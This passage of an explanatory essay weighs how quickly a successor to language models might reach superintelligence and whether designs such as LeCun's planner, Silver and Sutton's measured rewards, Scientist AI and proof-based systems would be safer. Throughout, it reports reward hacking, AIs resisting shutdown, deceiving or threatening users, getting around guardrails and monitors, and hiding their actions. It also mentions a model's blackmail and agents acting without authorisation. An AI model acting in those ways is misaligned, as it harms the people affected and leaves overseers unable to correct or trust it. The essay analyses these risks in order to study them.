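Byrnes expects the new method to resemble probabilistic programming at first, a branch of AI that beats a few benchmarks and has some enthusiasts but interests hardly anyone else. Once the method does something impressive, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large market, he guesses that superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, crossing the same gap with language models takes millions of person-years.

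The two routes can still take about the same time. Bostrom's rough formula is

speed of improvement = effort put into improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

Suppose the language-model route needs three million person-years and AI systems do the work of three million researchers. The project would take a year, and outsiders could hardly miss it. If the successor needs 30 person-years and 15 people work on it, it would take two years, but outsiders could easily miss a project that small.

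Byrnes's lower limit of zero allows for a single training run that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. The resulting AI would still have things to learn. If someone asked it about cryptocurrency and its training had never covered the subject, it might spend a day reading and experimenting and then understand it better than any human expert.

He expects little or no deployment before that. Language-model companies need revenue to pay for ever more computing, but developers of a cheap system would not face that pressure. Large improvements would be easy to find, so engineers would do better to improve the system than to prepare the current version for customers. Superintelligence might therefore arrive while its developers were still testing, in a world much like today's.

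### The AlphaZero comparison

Byrnes thinks imitation gives language models a natural ceiling. AlphaZero, by contrast, had no human games to copy, so human level was not a special point in its training. The method that made it a skilled player kept working, and more training took it far beyond any human.

Byrnes expects that getting a brain-like AGI to human-level understanding would be hard, but that going further would take little extra research. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while a language model trained without any grammatical text would not.

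The record from Go partly supports him. Greenblatt, who wrote a detailed reply to Byrnes's essay, cites a training run of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that also taught itself. Between the 15th and 40th hours, its Elo rating rose from about 2,400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4,000, somewhat better than the best. A player rated *d* points higher than an opponent has an expected score of

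1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so the program at hour 40 should have won about 9,999 games in 10,000 against itself at hour 15.

Greenblatt thinks the comparison supports a slower takeoff. He places a skilled human two standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above. AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations from each tenfold increase in computing, so he estimates that crossing the gap would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, crossing the same gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much computing. He also notes that successive Go and chess programs needed many years to get through the human range.

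AlphaZero could also play millions of games against itself, with exact rules and a clear result each time. A system learning to run a company would have to wait for customers to respond. AlphaZero is good evidence that a system that doesn't learn by imitating people need not stop at human level, but this difference makes it weak evidence about how quickly such a system would pass that level outside games.

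### The data centres are already there

Even if Byrnes is wrong about the graphics card, a successor to language models could improve abruptly because of a hardware overhang. Companies have already built computers for language models, so if researchers found a method that used those computers much better, they could apply it at full scale almost immediately.

Suppose a new method starts on ten chips and becomes dangerous on 100,000. If its developers had to build their own data centres and could quadruple their capacity every year, this 10,000-fold increase would take about 6.6 years. If the chips already existed, the developers would only have to rent or reassign them. In an Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander similarly argues that any frontier lab willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly supply enough computing to train models the size of a human brain.

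*Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported in July that 2026 alone would probably add another $745 billion to that total. By the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed over $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 breaks this down into $1.3 trillion of lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. The total overstates how much computing a successor to language models could use soon, because some of the contracts run for decades and some of the money will go on consumer devices and content licences. But companies with 30-year leases will still have data centres if language models disappoint.

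If Byrnes is also right about the graphics card, the same chips could run hundreds of millions of AGIs. He thinks the AGIs could then survive without people soon after the first one appeared, which would remove one reason an AI might have for keeping people alive.

The overhang could also give people more warning. A lab with a huge data centre can run an early, wasteful version of a new method, so the public might see a clumsy successor to language models years before anyone could build an efficient one.

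### The case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that AGI will already transform the world. He proposes a measurable test of whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in normal times.

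In a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but argued that it need not have much effect. He noted that an hour before physicists in Chicago achieved the first nuclear chain reaction, their pile was almost critical but useless. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for usefulness throughout its development.

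That answer works well for language models, which people have paid to use at many levels of ability, but less well for a successor that has to compete with them. Byrnes expects a new method to attract little money or attention until it does something language models can't, and language models can do far more now than when he wrote that in 2025. As they improve, a successor may have to get closer to human level before anyone has a commercial reason to notice it.

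Christiano's argument also applies to the advantages an AGI would have over people. Before a system reaches human level, developers can run it faster, give it more computing power and make more copies of it to compensate for whatever it does badly. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff still needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

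Greenblatt points to efficiency. He expects early versions to need perhaps 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime involves, and he expects closing that gap to take a while. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that pace, a 1,000-fold gap would take nearly seven years to close. The inefficient version would cost about $200 million to train at the commenter's starting price, which a large lab could afford.

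Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, disputes that pace. His check is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, while nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. He suggests a rough way to account for the saving:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 6 |
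| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

A brain-like AGI wouldn't get its abilities from human-made training data, and cheaper chips don't improve the method. Excluding gains from both leaves a factor of 12.5. If the first working version of a successor fell short of its best version by only that much, its developers could make up the difference with a dozen extra chips, and there would be no years of slow progress.

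Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that the comparison isn't strong evidence. The comparison also covers improvements made after the transformer was already working, so it doesn't show how many separate discoveries a new method would need. One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about 20. The commenter argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each discovery should have been useful by itself, and having only some of them might produce an AGI that was very expensive or no cleverer than an unskilled person. Another commenter replied that a steam engine copied part by part may do nothing until the last part is in place.

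Even if a new kind of AI required 20 discoveries, people might not get much warning. Suppose eight remain when the method first looks promising, and each takes 50 person-years. That is 400 person-years, 13 times Byrnes's upper guess. But a promising method would attract researchers, and 1,000 of them could finish in about five months if they didn't have to make the discoveries one after another. In that case, Byrnes could be badly wrong about the amount of research and still be right about how little time it would take.

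### Combining the old method with the new

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early successor with language models, so that its abilities add to a trend people are already watching. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way of learning. In his example, Alice says "huh?" when she doesn't understand Bob and may learn something, but she would learn less if part of her brain made her repeat whatever he said. Greenblatt answers that developers need only find some way of using human data, which needn't involve that kind of imitation.

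Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because labs have a strong commercial incentive to try many combinations and only one has to work. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who had built models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, expected AGI to look like a language model with extra parts attached. In that case, the warning would be that familiar kinds of progress sped up.

Language-model agents might also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts it, but says he isn't sure he would care, because the period that worries him starts after the discovery. More people would probably know about a discovery in a large lab than one in a basement, but the work might go faster there. Thirty person-years is about 60,000 working hours, which 10,000 agents at human speed could finish in six hours if they divided the work perfectly. Perfect division isn't possible, but even a few weeks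 would leave very little time to react.

Language models might also cause a fast takeoff without a new paradigm. 김 (2026), in *AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다* (in Korean), reports that 22 AI researchers warned in a September paper from a University of Cambridge programme that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, which in extreme cases could end in human extinction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that AI will run out of control. An earlier model published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave a median of three years between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. Language models have given people years of warning so far, but the last stage could still be short.

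### LeCun's forecast

박 reports that LeCun ruled out a sudden takeoff when he spoke in Seoul, because he expects AI to keep developing step by step. Deepali (2026), in *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit*, reports that he made a similar forecast in New Delhi in February.

The record of AI progress so far gives some support to LeCun's view that AI will improve gradually, but much of that record comes from systems that learned from human data. LeCun wants a completely new kind of system, and he can't infer from gradual progress in the old ones that the new one will improve gradually too.

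His own plans are a better argument that there would be warning. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he sees a role for Korean manufacturers in building AI for industry. If his company's early world models are used in factories, they will make mistakes there while they are still weak. Byrnes accepts that an early successor to language models might earn money in robotics, but thinks it could still look like a niche product shortly before superintelligence.

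### How many mistakes people could learn from

Suppose a lab needs four months to find a serious failure, change the training and test the result. A six-year takeoff would leave time for 18 such rounds, a two-year takeoff for six, and a six-month takeoff for only one. A system that became superintelligent during one training run would leave time for none.

On Christiano's view, developers could correct weak versions of a successor much as Anthropic corrected the blackmail in its early reasoning models, and governments would have time to understand what was happening. But they would have only a few years, in a world changing very quickly. On Byrnes's view, developers would have to learn most of what they needed from brains and toy models.

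Even tests of a real successor to language models might be misleading, because the system would keep learning afterwards. Byrnes also doesn't expect the new systems to help much with alignment, since any that could do useful alignment research would find it much easier to invent superintelligence. A lab with a large lead could deliberately slow down if it kept its method secret, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

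Even in a gradual takeoff, people might not learn in time. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, to avoid being caught by its operators, while one able to hide everything would act. If so, the most instructive failure might never happen while the system was weak. People also ignore warnings, as OpenAI did when its staff first saw an agent posting on the unauthorised message board.

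### What to look for beforehand

Some of these disagreements are open to testing before anybody builds a successor.

| What to watch | Expected before a sudden takeoff | Expected before a gradual one |
|---|---|---|
| Important new algorithms | They show their value in small, cheap experiments | They show it only at large scale |
| Early successors | They do nothing valuable that language models can't do | They do valuable new work for years, for example in factories |
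| Combinations with language models | Human data holds the new method back | Human data helps it |
| Going from skilled human to far superhuman | It takes little extra computing | It takes thousands of times as much |

Researchers can already study new algorithms at small scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies a central question in the debate about rapid self-improvement, which is whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a small group could find and test a successor to language models without the equipment that draws attention. Economic growth would be a much poorer guide if, as Yudkowsky expects, it stays on trend until the world abruptly ends.

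Evidence against a sudden takeoff would also be easier to recognise than evidence for one. As an invented example, suppose someone considers gradual and sudden takeoff equally likely, and gives a weak but useful successor a 50% chance of appearing by 2035 if takeoff will be gradual and a 5% chance if it will be sudden. If one appears by then, the probability of a sudden takeoff falls from 50% to 9%. If none does, it rises only to 66%, and the absence of a successor would also be consistent with AGI still being far away.

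## Could a successor be safer than language models?

A short warning would matter less if the new kind of AI were safe from the start. Several researchers who want to replace language models think it would be, and they have described their designs in enough detail for others to look for faults.

### LeCun's planner

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine with several connected parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. A world model predicts how each possible action would change that state. A cost module gives any state, real or predicted, a number that LeCun calls discomfort, and an actor searches for the actions that minimize it.

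The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*)

Designers write *IC*, the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change it. LeCun wants it fixed to stop the machine drifting towards bad behaviour. The cost might rise when a robot's battery runs low or when it gets too close to a fire. He also suggests social terms, so that the machine finds people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Meta AI, his employer at the time, published a summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, which adds a cost for breaking hard-coded rules.

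*TC* is the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Training reduces the difference between its prediction for a state stored in memory and the intrinsic cost that the machine recorded some time later. If a robot has twice run flat at the far end of a warehouse, its critic will come to predict a high cost there while the battery is still half full.

The machine plans as in LeCun's bottle example, except that it adds up the cost of every predicted state, not just the last. It carries out only the first action or two, then looks at the world again and replans.

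In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun separated the cost of the task from the cost of breaking safety rules, which he calls guardrails. The planning rule is then to

choose actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ to minimise *Task*(*s*ₙ), subject to *G*ᵢ(*s*ₖ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i* and every step *k*

where *s*ₖ is the state that the world model predicts after *k* actions. A guardrail's cost *G*ᵢ is zero when the state is acceptable and positive when it isn't. The guardrails apply to the whole predicted path, so a plan can't pass through a forbidden state on the way to a good one. In layered planning, they apply at every layer.

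Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a ward, and its one guardrail is never to come within a metre of a person. (The example is invented.)

| Plan | Delivery time | Closest approach to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight down the busy corridor | 2 minutes | 30 cm |
| Go round by the service lift | 5 minutes | 2 metres |
| Wait until the corridor clears | 9 minutes | 3 metres |

The corridor is fastest, but the guardrail rules it out, so the robot takes the lift.

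### Why LeCun calls this safe

LeCun says AI should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Training gives a chatbot only a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and people keep finding prompts that get around it. In LeCun's planner, the user supplies only the task, so no wording of the request changes the guardrails. A designer can also add a new guardrail without retraining the world model.

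LeCun also gave a mathematical argument that language models can't be controlled. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. He concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

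That argument looks much weaker now. It assumes that every mistake is final, but a model that reasons in writing can notice and correct its errors, and models now routinely succeed at tasks that take many thousands of tokens. His other complaint in the lecture, that language models mimic behaviour from their training text, has held up better. For example, the Claude model wrote that its secret goal was making paperclips.

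Safety by design has a good record in narrow machines. In a chemical plant, the guardrails are limits on things like temperature and pressure, and engineers know roughly what the limits should be. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, seems to have such uses in mind. Its *Real World. Real Intelligence* lists industrial process control as the first application, followed by automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. In it, the company promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but doesn't explain how anyone would write the guardrails and reports no tests of them.

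Even if the designers know what to write, three details of the design weaken the promise. One is that the guardrails may act as penalties rather than limits. The planning rule above treats each guardrail as a limit, but LeCun's slides describe minimising the guardrail costs together with the task cost. A penalty is equivalent to a limit only if it is larger than any task could be worth. In the 2022 design, a module called the configurator also adjusts the weights on the terms of the intrinsic cost to suit the task, although the terms themselves are fixed. Suppose that coming too close to a person costs the hospital robot 10 points and each minute of delay costs 1. The corridor takes 2 minutes but is crowded, so it costs 12. The lift takes 5 minutes and costs 5, so the robot takes the lift. If the configurator treats a delivery as urgent and counts each minute as 4, the corridor costs 18 and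 the lift 20, and the robot drives through the crowd. LeCun's 2024 slides call the guardrails immutable, which would prevent this if the weights are immutable too.

The second is uncertainty. The world model can't predict everything, and LeCun says the machine can plan for the worst case or for the average one. A robot that planned for the worst case could never enter a corridor, because somebody might step out of any doorway. If it instead accepts a one in 1,000 chance of a collision on each trip, it has about a 39% chance of at least one collision in 500 trips.

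The third is habit. Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes training a fast network to reproduce the planner's choices. That network uses neither the world model nor the costs when it acts. Once a skill becomes a habit, its safety depends on how well the network handles new situations, and LeCun criticises language models for handling those badly. Designers could check every habitual action against the guardrails, but they would lose some of the speed gained by skipping the planner.

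### Satisfying a guardrail and defeating it

The hospital robot has another option if its world model is good enough to include fire alarms. It can set one off, wait for the corridor to empty and deliver the medicine in three minutes without coming within a metre of anybody. This plan obeys the guardrail and is two minutes faster than taking the lift. The designers can add a guardrail against false alarms, but then the planner will choose the next best plan, which might be locking the doors of the wards along the corridor. A 2016 essay that Byrnes cites calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy".

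Byrnes, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), accepts much of LeCun's picture of future AI but objects that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper offers only a few sentence fragments on how to make the machine kind, so Byrnes worked out what they might mean in practice.

In his version, paid raters watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions. The designers train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, then freeze the network and put it inside the cost module. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. The table uses his scores for the drugged people and invented scores for the care home.

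| Question | Ordinary afternoon in a care home | People strapped to beds with drips |
|---|---|---|
| Am I interacting with people? | 6 | 10 |
| Are people nearby feeling joy? | 6 | 10 |
| Am I in people's company? | 8 | 10 |
| Is somebody praising me? | 3 | 10 |
| Is somebody in pain? | 2 | 0 |
| Total, subtracting the last score | 21 | 40 |

Byrnes doesn't think the AI would necessarily buy heroin, since it might avoid the drug for the same reason people do. But he guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely.

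His technical worry is that two networks have to judge situations unlike any they have learned from. The frozen network has to rate scenes that the raters never saw, and the critic has to rate plans that the AI has never tried. The AI's own search makes both problems worse. Suppose it likes watching films of happy people and starts to edit its own. While trying out settings, it may find a strange visual texture that makes the frozen network give absurdly high scores. Unlike a hacker probing from outside, the planner looks for such flaws whenever it searches for a lower cost.

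Some of the other drives that LeCun lists would work against human control. An AI that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging, and a curious one has a reason to escape people who keep it bored. Byrnes thinks leaving out such drives wouldn't help much. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and even an AI that only wants to design a better solar cell has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then design one.

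In defence of the design, one commenter suggested that the cost module would read the world model's internal description of events, not the raw video. That would deal with the doctored films, because a good world model would recognise a film as a film. But another commenter pointed out that the internal description keeps changing as the machine learns, while the intrinsic cost can't change. If the cost module reads human pain from one set of numbers, and later learning moves that information to another, the unchanged guardrail will no longer measure pain. The designers could freeze the world model too, but then the machine would lose the continual learning that was supposed to make it better than a language model.

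The other suggestion was to train a transformer on text and video and have it rate how a typical person would feel about each situation. This would give the planner a language model's grasp of what people mean, and the transformer would probably rate the false alarm and the drips poorly. But the planner would still search for situations that the transformer misjudges. A commenter replying to Byrnes pointed out that GPT-4 could already reason about morality. Byrnes answered that he knew of no way to turn films or internet text into a plausible version of the brain's own cost function. A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might answer some of these criticisms.

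Byrnes does see one advantage for safety researchers in this kind of machine. Its world model and its critic are separate, and researchers know where each is stored in memory, what it does and how it learns. Even if each is a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret, knowing which is which lets them intervene in ways that would be impossible if the two were mixed together. In a chatbot, the same weights hold the model's knowledge and whatever aims it has.

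### Rewards taken from measurements

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a different source for the objective. Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. They expect AI to go far beyond human ability by learning mostly from its own experience, and they give AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, as an early example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error.

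Chatbot developers reward an answer when a person judges it to be good. Silver and Sutton think this puts a ceiling on the AI, because it can never find a strategy that its raters don't appreciate. They would reward the measured result. A cooking assistant would earn its reward when somebody reports that the cake tasted good, and not when an expert approves of the recipe. A health assistant's reward might be

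reward = *w*₁ × heart-rate score + *w*₂ × hours of sleep + *w*₃ × steps taken

The user says something like "improve my fitness", and a neural network chooses which measurements to include in the reward and how to weight them. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback changes the weights. The system therefore learns at two levels. At the lower level, the agent acts to get more reward, and at the upper level, the reward changes to satisfy the user.

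Silver and Sutton claim several safety benefits. The agent could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behavior. People could correct a bad reward step by step, so they could change the goal of a system told to make paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. Learning from the physical world also takes time, as in a drug trial, and this might slow down runaway self-improvement. But they concede that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in, that AI that doesn't reason in human terms could be harder to interpret, and that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

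Silver and Sutton make the objective adjustable so that people can repair it, whereas LeCun makes it permanent so that it can't drift. A mistake in LeCun's objective would therefore remain until somebody rebuilt the machine. Silver and Sutton's machine could drift away from a correct objective, because anything that influences the user's feedback also influences the objective.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes starts with the fitness example. The AI could force the user to exercise forever by threatening to kill them, or drug them so that they sleep longer. It could also strap their step counter to a paint shaker and record 432,000 steps a day at five shakes a second.

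A user who noticed the paint shaker would complain, and the upper level would reduce the weight on steps. The agent would then do better by raising another measurement, perhaps with the drugs. Byrnes imagines a system that can mix 100 measurements and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". He thinks every possible mixture would reward something dangerous, so choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. Rewarding only the user's satisfaction wouldn't help either, because the AI could deceive or threaten the user into pressing the right button.

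The proposal depends on people being able to see a problem, switch the agent off and change the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works well now and will keep working for a while, but he argues that it will stop working once the AI is good enough at planning to find ways around being switched off. He also worries that successful corrections would mislead developers, who would remove each visible sign of deception, think they had solved the problem and carry on building more capable agents.

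One commenter thought developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to get extreme capabilities, because agents that cheat are less useful. Byrnes agreed companies would soon fix the kind of cheating that o3 was known for. A second commenter expected such fixes to work in every case people tested and then fail in an extreme one. The first commenter's argument applies only to cheating that customers notice, because companies don't lose sales over cheating that goes unnoticed.

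A shorter horizon might make the agent safer. An AI rewarded for improving your fitness over the next hour has little reason to take control of your life. Byrnes notes that other DeepMind researchers have studied such a method, called MONA, and want to avoid long-term plans that people can't understand. Silver and Sutton see those plans as a main attraction of their agents. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and agrees, with regret, that real AGI probably needs long-term goals.

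The slowness of the physical world limits progress in medicine, but it would probably slow AI research much less, since most AI experiments run on computers. Runaway improvement would start in AI research, so this limit would probably do little to slow it.

After an exchange with Byrnes on X, Sutton explained his view of rewards in Patel's interview of September 2025. "The reward function is arbitrary", he said. In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it might involve nuts. He would add a reward for understanding the environment better, which is the curiosity that Byrnes worries about. He also described an agent with a policy, a value function, a perception module and a model of the world, which is similar to LeCun's and Byrnes's designs. All three designs leave the reward function for someone else to specify.

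Sutton may mind leaving it blank less than the others would. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in a 2023 discussion that granting autonomy to advanced AI agents may be desirable and even necessary. Someone with that view has less reason to count an agent with its own aims as a failure. Silver takes the danger more seriously, and Byrnes credits him with calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and recognising the problem of specification gaming. But Byrnes doesn't think any of Silver's proposals would solve that problem.

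### AI that only answers questions

Both of those designs act to change the world, so both have an objective that can go wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would not act to change the world. Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, and Michael Cohen made the earlier argument about the box and the camera. One part of Scientist AI produces theories that explain the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer.

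A Scientist AI would learn to explain what people say instead of imitating it. A language model trained on many advertisements that include the sentence "this drug is safe" becomes more likely to write that sentence. A Scientist AI would look for the best explanation of why people wrote it, which might be that the drug is safe or that they were selling it.

It also keeps several theories in play instead of relying on the likeliest. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings on a power grid, and somebody asks the Scientist AI how likely the change is to cause a blackout. (The numbers are invented.)

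| Theory of how the grid works | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of a blackout if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Backup lines take the extra load | 60% | 0.1% |
| Backup lines take most of it | 30% | 1% |
| Backup lines have a hidden fault | 10% | 40% |

The overall chance of a blackout is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.4%. A system that used only the most likely theory would have answered 0.1%. If the operators block any change with more than a 1% chance of causing a blackout, they would block this one given the first estimate but allow it given the second.

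Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to stop such a system developing aims of its own. Its training objective wouldn't depend on interactions with the real world, so training would never reward it for making something happen. A prediction can also change the event it is about, as an election forecast might, and a system that preferred accurate forecasts could learn to exploit that. To guard against this, users could ask it to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, which would bring it closer to the single best solution to its training objective.

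They think a Scientist AI could help people do research, act as a guardrail by checking the actions of riskier AI agents, and help researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely. It would not need to choose goals to help with research, because probabilities are enough to show which experiment would be most informative. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If one gives experiment A a 90% chance of a positive result and the other gives it 10%, running A should yield about 0.53 bits of information. If the theories give experiment B chances of 60% and 50%, running B should yield about 0.007 bits. A person can see that A is better and run it.

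The Scientist AI may be an exception to Byrnes's claim that AI can do impressive things only by imitating people or by pursuing outcomes. It would search for theories that fit the data, and drugging people or locking them up doesn't make a theory fit any better. No one knows whether such a system could invent a new science. Byrnes thinks new ideas have to be tested by using them, and here people would have to do that, which would slow progress.

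Slower progress leads to the main practical objection, which is competition. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that the leading AI companies are concentrating on agents, and a customer who wants a job done will prefer an AI that does it to one that gives advice about it. It would also be easy to turn an advisory AI into an agent. Somebody could ask a Scientist AI which of ten actions was most likely to raise a company's profits, carry out the answer automatically and ask again. That loop is a planner, with profit as its objective and the Scientist AI as its world model. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to withhold harmful predictions, but anyone able to run the system themselves could leave that copy out.

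The Scientist AI paper responds in part by accepting that companies will build agents and proposing that the Scientist AI supervise them. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the operators block the action if that probability exceeds a limit they have chosen. This requires someone to define harm. The paper concedes that it seems impossible to define morally wrong behaviour formally without listing every case, just as lawmakers can't write a law without loopholes.

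A guardrail that can assess questions in ordinary words is better than one based on a distance in metres, but people still have to choose the right question. A guardrail that checks "Is anyone likely to be hurt?" might let the hospital robot set off its false alarm, while "Would the hospital object?" would probably lead it to stop the robot. A surgical robot injures its patient with every cut, so its guardrail would have to weigh the injury against the benefit and take account of the patient's consent.

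An agent can also try many plans. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and the agent submits 5,000 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39%. An agent that learned from each refusal would have a better chance. Operators could limit the number of attempts or treat repeated refusals as an alarm, but this would be harder with LeCun's planner because the search happens inside it.

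### Systems with proofs

Another approach is to ask for a proof instead of a probability. Developers would write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and an exact statement of what the system must never do, and a program would check a proof that it never does it. The length of these proofs may not be a major obstacle, because computers have now checked 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

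A proof, however, depends on the model and the statement that people wrote. A proof that the hospital robot never comes within a metre of anybody would still be valid if the robot set off fire alarms. If the model assumed that people walk at normal speed, the proof would not cover a child who runs out of a side room. This approach works very well for a lift controller, where engineers can list the ways in which a lift might hurt someone. For a general assistant, writing the statement is difficult in the same way as writing LeCun's guardrails or defining harm for a Scientist AI.

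### The designs compared

| Design | Where the objective comes from | Can people inspect it? | What happens when it is wrong | Has anyone tested it at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current language model | Human text, then feedback and checkable tasks | Only indirectly, through the model's behaviour, reasoning and internal activity | Developers retrain the model, so far in time | Yes, and its failures are well known |
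| LeCun's planner | Costs that designers write, plus a trained critic | The written costs, yes; the critic, hardly at all | The machine finds plans that satisfy the costs, and only a redesign removes the mistake | Engineers use narrow versions routinely, but nobody has shown that it keeps a general planner safe |
| Agent with measured rewards | Measurements, with weights that user feedback adjusts | The measurements, yes; the network that weights them and what the agent learns to want, much less | The user corrects it, if they notice and the agent lets them | In games and simulators with clear rewards |
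| Scientist AI | Training to explain data; people supply the questions | Its explanations should be readable | It gives a bad answer, which does harm if somebody acts on it | The 2025 paper sets out a research plan |
| System with a proof | A statement that people write | Yes, completely | The proof holds and the system still does harm | On narrow software |

People can read an objective and still miss what it leaves out. Anybody can read the hospital robot's guardrail, but almost nobody would notice that it doesn't stop the robot from setting off a fire alarm. A language model has no such rule to read, but if you asked it to deliver medicine quickly without bumping into anyone, it would probably understand that you didn't want an evacuation. LeCun's planner has the advantage when people can list the dangers in advance. Otherwise the language model does, provided that it acts on what it understands,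 which the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not do.

The designs also differ in how much damage a mistake does. A wrong answer from a Scientist AI does damage only if somebody acts on it, whereas a planner acts on its own mistakes. That makes the Scientist AI the most promising of these designs as a safer successor, but also the one that companies have the least commercial reason to build and leave as it is.

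Tests of early versions would be useful, but they could mislead. If the first hospital robot's world model left out fire alarms, the robot would take the service lift on every delivery, and the guardrail would pass every test. The false alarm would become possible only after the world model improved, and by then the designers would have years of evidence that the guardrail worked.

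## Does calling language models overhyped weaken the case for regulating frontier AI?

Nothing obliges the builders of any of these designs to test them. Whether governments should regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems and the companies that build them, is a separate dispute, and people who oppose regulation often point to the weakness of language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

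1. Language models are much less capable than the companies selling them claim.
2. AI that could escape human control is therefore a long way off.
3. Rules to prevent a loss of control are therefore premature, and mostly help the big companies that can afford to follow them.

### Who makes the argument

LeCun opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm from models costing at least $100 million to train, if they had failed to take appropriate precautions. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign it. LeCun replied, according to VentureBeat, that the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" and were naive about "how difficult the next steps in AI will be". In a July post reproduced by Fortune (2024), he had written that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI",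 meaning models that anybody can download and modify. He also predicted that Meta, then his employer, would be fine but that start-ups would "just die" (The Nation, 2024). He has also warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

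White House advisers took up the argument in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and disappointed many people who had expected a leap. Within days David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. His reasons, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), were that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, which he thought couldn't happen if one of them had begun to improve itself rapidly. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

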